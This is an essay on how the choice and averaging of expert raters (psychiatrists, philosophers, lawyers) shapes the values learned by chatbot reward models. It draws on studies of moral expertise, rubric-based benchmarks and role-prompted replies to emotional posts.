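Even if a psychiatrist reports exactly what she thinks of every answer, her scores combine judgements about facts her training covers, such as whether a dose is safe, with judgements about what a chatbot ought to do, such as how firmly it should tell a suicidal user to call a crisis line. Her medical degree is good evidence that she is right about the dose, but much weaker evidence that she is right about how firm to be. A reward model trained on her scores learns both kinds of judgement in the same way.

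### One score for two questions

A man tells a chatbot that he has had thoughts of suicide for several weeks but has no plan to act on them. He asks whether he can take a second sleeping tablet tonight. Answer A clearly tells him not to exceed the prescribed dose and to call a crisis line now. Answer B is vague about the tablet but mentions the crisis line, asks how he is feeling and invites him to keep talking.

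Two psychiatrists score the answers out of ten, with up to five points for medical content and five for approach. They agree on the medical content, but the first thinks a chatbot should be directive with anyone who mentions suicide, and the second thinks orders drive people away.

| Answer | Medical content (both) | Approach (first psychiatrist) | First psychiatrist's total | Approach (second psychiatrist) | Second psychiatrist's total |
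|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 8 |

The average is 8 for A and 6 for B. If the developer adds a third psychiatrist who thinks like the second, the averages become 7.3 and 6.7. If the whole panel thinks like the second, B averages 8 and A averages 6, although every psychiatrist on it knows that A gives better medical advice. So whoever picks the panel decides how directive the chatbot will be, perhaps without noticing.

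The developer also can't tell from a total score what was wrong with an answer. The second psychiatrist gives A a 6 because it is accurate but too bossy. A kind answer with a dangerous mistake about the tablet could also get a 6, but it would need a different correction.

Asking for two separate scores would help, but the questions can't be fully separated. A pharmacologist may estimate that a dose seriously harms one patient in 10,000. Whether that makes it "safe" depends on how much the patient gains from the drug and how much risk he is willing to take. The question of firmness is also partly factual, because it matters whether people who are told to call a crisis line do so. Psychiatrists may know less about such facts than their patients assume. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians' predictions of suicide risk were only slightly better than chance.

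### Treating common conduct as ethical

Developers could avoid these questions by assuming that professionals behave ethically by default, so that a system that learns their judgements also learns good ethics. Few developers state this assumption. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), a review of attempts to train ethical behaviour, found that most of the algorithms it surveyed did not specify who decides what is right.

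In *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Wu and Lin (2017) explicitly assume that most human behaviour is ethical, referring to people in general. They want the designer of a shopping robot to be able to reward it only for shopping. Under their assumption, the robot would learn from records of ordinary people's everyday behaviour to help lost children and avoid hurting anyone.

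Their method estimates how likely a person is to take each action in a given situation, and then adjusts the robot's reward:

- a penalty of c × D if people almost never take the action and the robot is more likely to take it than they are
- a bonus of c′ × D if people usually take the action and the robot is less likely to take it than they are
- no change otherwise

Here c and c′ are weights that the designer chooses. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the robot and the people choose each action with the same probability and grows as those probabilities move further apart.

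In one test, a simulated robot had to cross a room to fetch milk. There were 16 babies in the room, five of them crying, and the task reward didn't depend on them. With the adjustment, the robot learned to avoid the quiet babies and comfort the crying ones, and it comforted more of them than the simulated people did. But Wu and Lin generated the human records with a program that followed these two rules 95% of the time, so the experiment shows that the method can learn a norm that nearly everybody obeys. It isn't evidence that most people are ethical, because Wu and Lin built that assumption into the data.

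The method gives bad results when the assumption is false. Suppose that ten people pass an injured stranger, and six walk on while four stop. At the setting Wu and Lin used, the formula multiplies the odds of the more common action by 19 for each extra person who chose it. Two more people walked on than stopped, so the odds of walking on are 19² = 361 to 1. The method therefore estimates that people stop only 0.3% of the time, and it penalises a robot that stops more often. A reward model based on the Bradley–Terry formula would also favour walking on, but less strongly.

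Wu and Lin try to reduce such errors by using records of people with many different goals. If joggers, shoppers and commuters all do something, it is more likely to come from an ethical rule than from one particular goal. Members of a profession lack this variety because they share training, a way of earning money and a fear of lawsuits. If nearly every doctor ends an answer by recommending an appointment, the reason could be concern for the patient or protection against a complaint, and a reward model cannot distinguish the two.

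### Whether some people are better judges of right and wrong

A developer could drop the assumption about ordinary conduct and look for people who are especially good at moral questions. Many philosophers once denied that giving moral advice was part of their profession's work, a view Singer (2024) illustrates with a remark by the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad. Singer recalls writing a short article called "Moral Experts" in 1972 to challenge that view.

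As Singer explains in the extract in *Writings on an Ethical Life*, reaching a sound moral conclusion requires gathering information, selecting what is relevant, combining it with a basic moral position and watching for one's own bias. A person who enjoys meat, for example, may reason badly about animals. Someone who knows the concepts and arguments and has plenty of time should therefore be right more often than someone who doesn't. This is plausible, but it only partly supports relying on the typical expert rater. A doctor has much of the relevant information about an illness, but she may have no training in moral argument, and the data firm may give her only a few minutes.

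Archard (2011), in *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts*, rejects four common reasons for doubting that philosophers have moral expertise: that they disagree too much, that nobody can identify the experts, that morality isn't objective, and that ordinary people ignore the advice. Archard objects instead that philosophers ultimately base their theories on common-sense morality, which ordinary people already understand and live by. Philosophers may be better at developing it into a full set of judgements, but autonomy and democracy are reasons for others not to defer to them. Gordon (2014), in *Moral Philosophers Are Moral Experts! A Reply to David Archard*, disputes the argument from common-sense morality.

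Even if Gordon is right, the point about autonomy and democracy remains. Singer's argument is about who is more likely to be right, and a person can be more likely to be right without being entitled to decide for others. Readers of an ethicist's book are free to disagree with it, but an expert whose scores train a chatbot influences the advice it gives to people who don't know she exists.

Research on professional philosophers also gives reasons for caution. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012) asked philosophers and other people to judge pairs of moral dilemmas, including cases in which one person must die to save five. The order of the cases affected philosophers' judgements roughly as much as other people's, and also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. In a 2015 follow-up, the effects persisted when the researchers encouraged people to reflect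 before answering. This counts against the objection that a quick survey doesn't give philosophers the time that Singer's argument requires.

Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust (2014) compared what professors think with what they do. About 60% of ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. But 37% of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, against 45% of the non-philosophers, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. This is weak evidence against the ethicists' judgement, since a doctor who smokes can still be right that smoking is harmful. The gap between belief and behaviour matters more for a method like Wu and Lin's, because a system that learned from what ethicists eat would pick up little of what they believe about eating meat.

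Philosophers may be more useful for improving people's reasoning than for telling them what to conclude. In *How moral philosophers can help society*, Mintz-Woo (2025) argues that philosophers help people make informed choices by setting out the benefits and drawbacks of different views, while leaving room for disagreement about how much each drawback matters.

*MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning in AI systems, applies a similar idea. Its developers hired 53 specialists in moral philosophy, about two-thirds of them with doctorates, who wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. Most criteria concern the reasoning, such as whether an answer identifies the people affected, but about 8% penalise or rule out harmful advice. To check that the criteria didn't favour a particular conclusion, the developers had two groups of other experts write good answers to 30 dilemmas, arguing for opposite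 actions. The groups' average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Even so, *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) reports that 44% of the philosophers' rubrics break the benchmark's own rule about generality, and that rewriting them to follow it raised AI models' scores by an average of 18.4 points. A model may therefore have lost points for reasoning well in a way the rubric's writer didn't anticipate.

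Zhu and Lazar also asked AI models to write rubrics for the same dilemmas. The rubrics from three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the content of the philosophers' rubrics, and Zhu and Lazar conclude that AI systems are much better at moral reasoning than people thought. This goes too far, because the comparison mainly measures the ability to list considerations, which is evidently much easier than using them. LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small and old model, covered 86%, more than Google's far more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro. But when the models had to discuss the dilemmas, LLaMA scored only 54% and Gemini 72%.

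### An AI model compared with an ethicist

In 2025 Danica Dillion, Kurt Gray and colleagues published a comparison of advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and the well-known moral philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the New York Times column *The Ethicist*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 of these dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, but the ratings for nuance did not differ significantly. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) calls the advantage slight.

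The study measured perceived expertise, and a model can seem wiser without being so. Aharoni and Fernandes (2024), in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, had found that people also rated GPT-4's moral reasoning above other people's. A reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes such results to the way the models write. Appiah, according to Knowledge at Wharton, credits the models' persuasiveness and their ability to find a "cultural average". An average opinion will offend few raters, but the majority can be wrong about a moral question, as it once was about slavery.

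Moral advice may influence people even without a good argument. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), ChatGPT advised people on whether to sacrifice one life to save five, and its advice influenced them whether or not it included a reason.

The people who rated Appiah's advice were also laypeople, who might miss flaws that a specialist would notice. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, therefore recruited academics and clergy as well. To reduce differences in style, they showed GPT-4 an example of Appiah's writing. Laypeople preferred its advice to Appiah's 60% of the time, and the experts did so 56% of the time. But only 11 experts made these choices, and the confidence interval corresponds to a preference between 34% and 75%. The result therefore doesn't show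 whether experts would notice flaws that laypeople miss.

Judging chatbots by their ratings is also circular, because developers train them to write answers that people rate highly. High ratings show that the training worked, but they provide little evidence about whether the ratings were the right target.

### Standards written for one client

Whole professions have debated their codes, and their members already have to follow them, so professional codes look like a better source of standards. But most of the rules describe duties to a particular person. Under the American Medical Association's principles, a doctor caring for a patient must put her responsibility to that patient first. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, lawyers must protect a client's secrets and may not represent both sides of the same lawsuit.

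A chatbot can help a tenant write a complaint and then help the landlord answer it. Lawyers who rate these responses will tend to reward whatever strengthens the case of the person asking, as their professional code teaches them to do. Training on such ratings produces a chatbot that argues for whoever is using it, without the opposing lawyer and judge who keep that loyalty in check in court.

Clinical guidelines have the same limitation. Jafari and colleagues note that they were designed for clinicians who look after a patient over time, and give a rater no direct way to judge a single reply. BMJ's *Against ethical experts* (2021) argues that ethics in medicine is part of the clinical situation itself, and that philosophical theory can obscure what a clinician has learned from her relationship with a patient. If so, a doctor who judges an answer to a stranger has lost much of what made her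 ethical judgement good. She has also lost the responsibility that comes with treating a patient. A response in Bioethics Today to an article on bioethics expertise observes that a doctor can take responsibility for treating her patients, whereas an ethical expert can't do so for the people she advises. An expert rater is like the ethical expert, since she never learns who read the answer.

The number of readers also changes the question. Suppose 100,000 people send a chatbot the same message about chest pain, and 99% of them have strained a muscle. A doctor seeing one of them would examine him, but the rater has to choose one answer for them all. Telling everyone to go to hospital would send 99,000 people there unnecessarily, and telling everyone to rest would keep 1,000 people with a more serious problem at home. A chatbot that asks a few questions first can reduce both numbers, but not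 to zero. Health authorities make this kind of choice when they set the starting age for cancer screening. Their decisions are a closer precedent than a doctor's duty to her patient, and they usually have to defend them in public.

### Experts and users

Users have a strong claim to be consulted about such choices because they know their own circumstances and will live with the consequences. Patients can also notice what professionals miss. For example, their reports of knee pain revealed signs on X-rays that the standard grading scale omits. The best argument for relying on experts instead is that people may like an answer that is bad for them.

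Chi and colleagues tested whether users and trained raters notice the same things. They had GPT-5.6 reply to 2,991 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice, once with no assigned role, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. They then measured how much each reply soothed the poster, reframed the situation or endorsed the poster's view of it. For example, if a man writes that his sister ignores his calls because she doesn't care about him, a reply could soothe him by saying that this must hurt, reframe the situation by suggesting that she may be overwhelmed at work, or endorse his view by agreeing that she doesn't care.

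Replies written in the role of a friend or a therapist were more soothing than replies written with no role. The friend role led to more endorsement and less reframing than no role, and the therapist role had the opposite effect. Replies in the friend role agreed with the writer's explanation of events 13 percentage points more often than those in the therapist role.

Ninety-four American adults found the three versions about equally helpful, with averages of 2.73 for no role, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist on a scale from 0 to 4. They also rated the specific behaviours, as did two annotators from a university counselling programme. The annotators agreed on 30 instances of endorsement, but a majority of the lay raters identified only 18 of them. Training on users' ratings of helpfulness would therefore do little to stop a chatbot from agreeing with each user's account of a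 family quarrel.

The advantage of training is less certain than it appears from the 18 out of 30 result, because the 95% interval for that proportion runs from 42% to 75% and the 30 instances exclude every case on which the two annotators disagreed. They disagreed often, with a weighted kappa for endorsement of only 0.40. The average lay score agreed with the average annotator score about as well, at 0.41, but this comparison favors the lay raters because averages are more reliable than individual ratings. The lay raters were reading about other people's problems, so the study doesn't show how people judge replies about their own.

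Chi and colleagues also did not show that endorsement is harmful. They did not follow the writers to see how they felt later, and they acknowledge that agreement can be right for someone who really was treated unfairly. Whether a reply endorses a view is mostly a question of description, and training can help people answer it. How often a chatbot should endorse people's views depends partly on how those people fare afterwards, which researchers could measure. It also depends on what people want from a chatbot that acts as a friend, and a counsellor has no special authority on that.

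Chi and colleagues propose using both user ratings of how a reply feels and clinically informed checks for particular behaviours. This is sensible, but it leaves open which should prevail when users love a reply that clinicians would mark down.

### Averaging as a policy

Jafari and colleagues call averaging experts' scores a policy choice, and an example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 users who mention suicide are in immediate danger. A directive answer gets 12 of those 20 to seek help, and a gentle one gets 8. But the directive answer also makes 200 of the other 980 users close the chat, compared with 50 for the gentle one.

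The directive answer therefore gets four more people in danger to seek help and loses 150 more conversations. It is the better answer only if getting one such person to seek help matters more than keeping about 38 others talking. Psychiatrists can help estimate how many people will respond in each way, though data on actual users would be better. Their training doesn't settle whether 38 is too many. When a developer averages the scores of a directive psychiatrist and a gentle one, the average implies an answer to that question, but nobody chose that answer or can say what it is.

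The people who lose the conversations may also have little other support. Jafari and colleagues cite an estimate that 11 years pass between the first symptoms of a mental illness and the start of treatment. They argue that patients, carers, peer supporters and community health workers have their own knowledge of how a chatbot should behave, and they expect including these groups to increase disagreement. More disagreement would make a score less reliable, but a panel that leaves out the people who would lose a conversation is likely to underestimate how much losing it matters.

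It was easier to see whose ethics an early system called MedEthEx had learned than it is with a reward model. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* explains that a medical ethicist trained MedEthEx on cases such as a patient refusing treatment. For each possible response, she rated how strongly four duties applied, including respect for autonomy and avoiding harm, and then said which response was right. A reward model can be trained on contradictory verdicts and still produce a score, whereas MedEthEx needed a definite verdict on every case and so could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed. This was a serious limitation, but people could identify the ethicist whose judgments it had learned.

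Jafari and colleagues recommend that developers disclose which experts' perspectives shaped a system. For subjects such as suicide, a developer could also publish its rule for when the chatbot will urge someone to call for help and when it will keep talking. Clinicians and patients could then be invited to criticise the rule before any rating begins. Expert raters would judge whether answers follow the rule, which is closer to the task on which Spring Health's clinicians agreed well.
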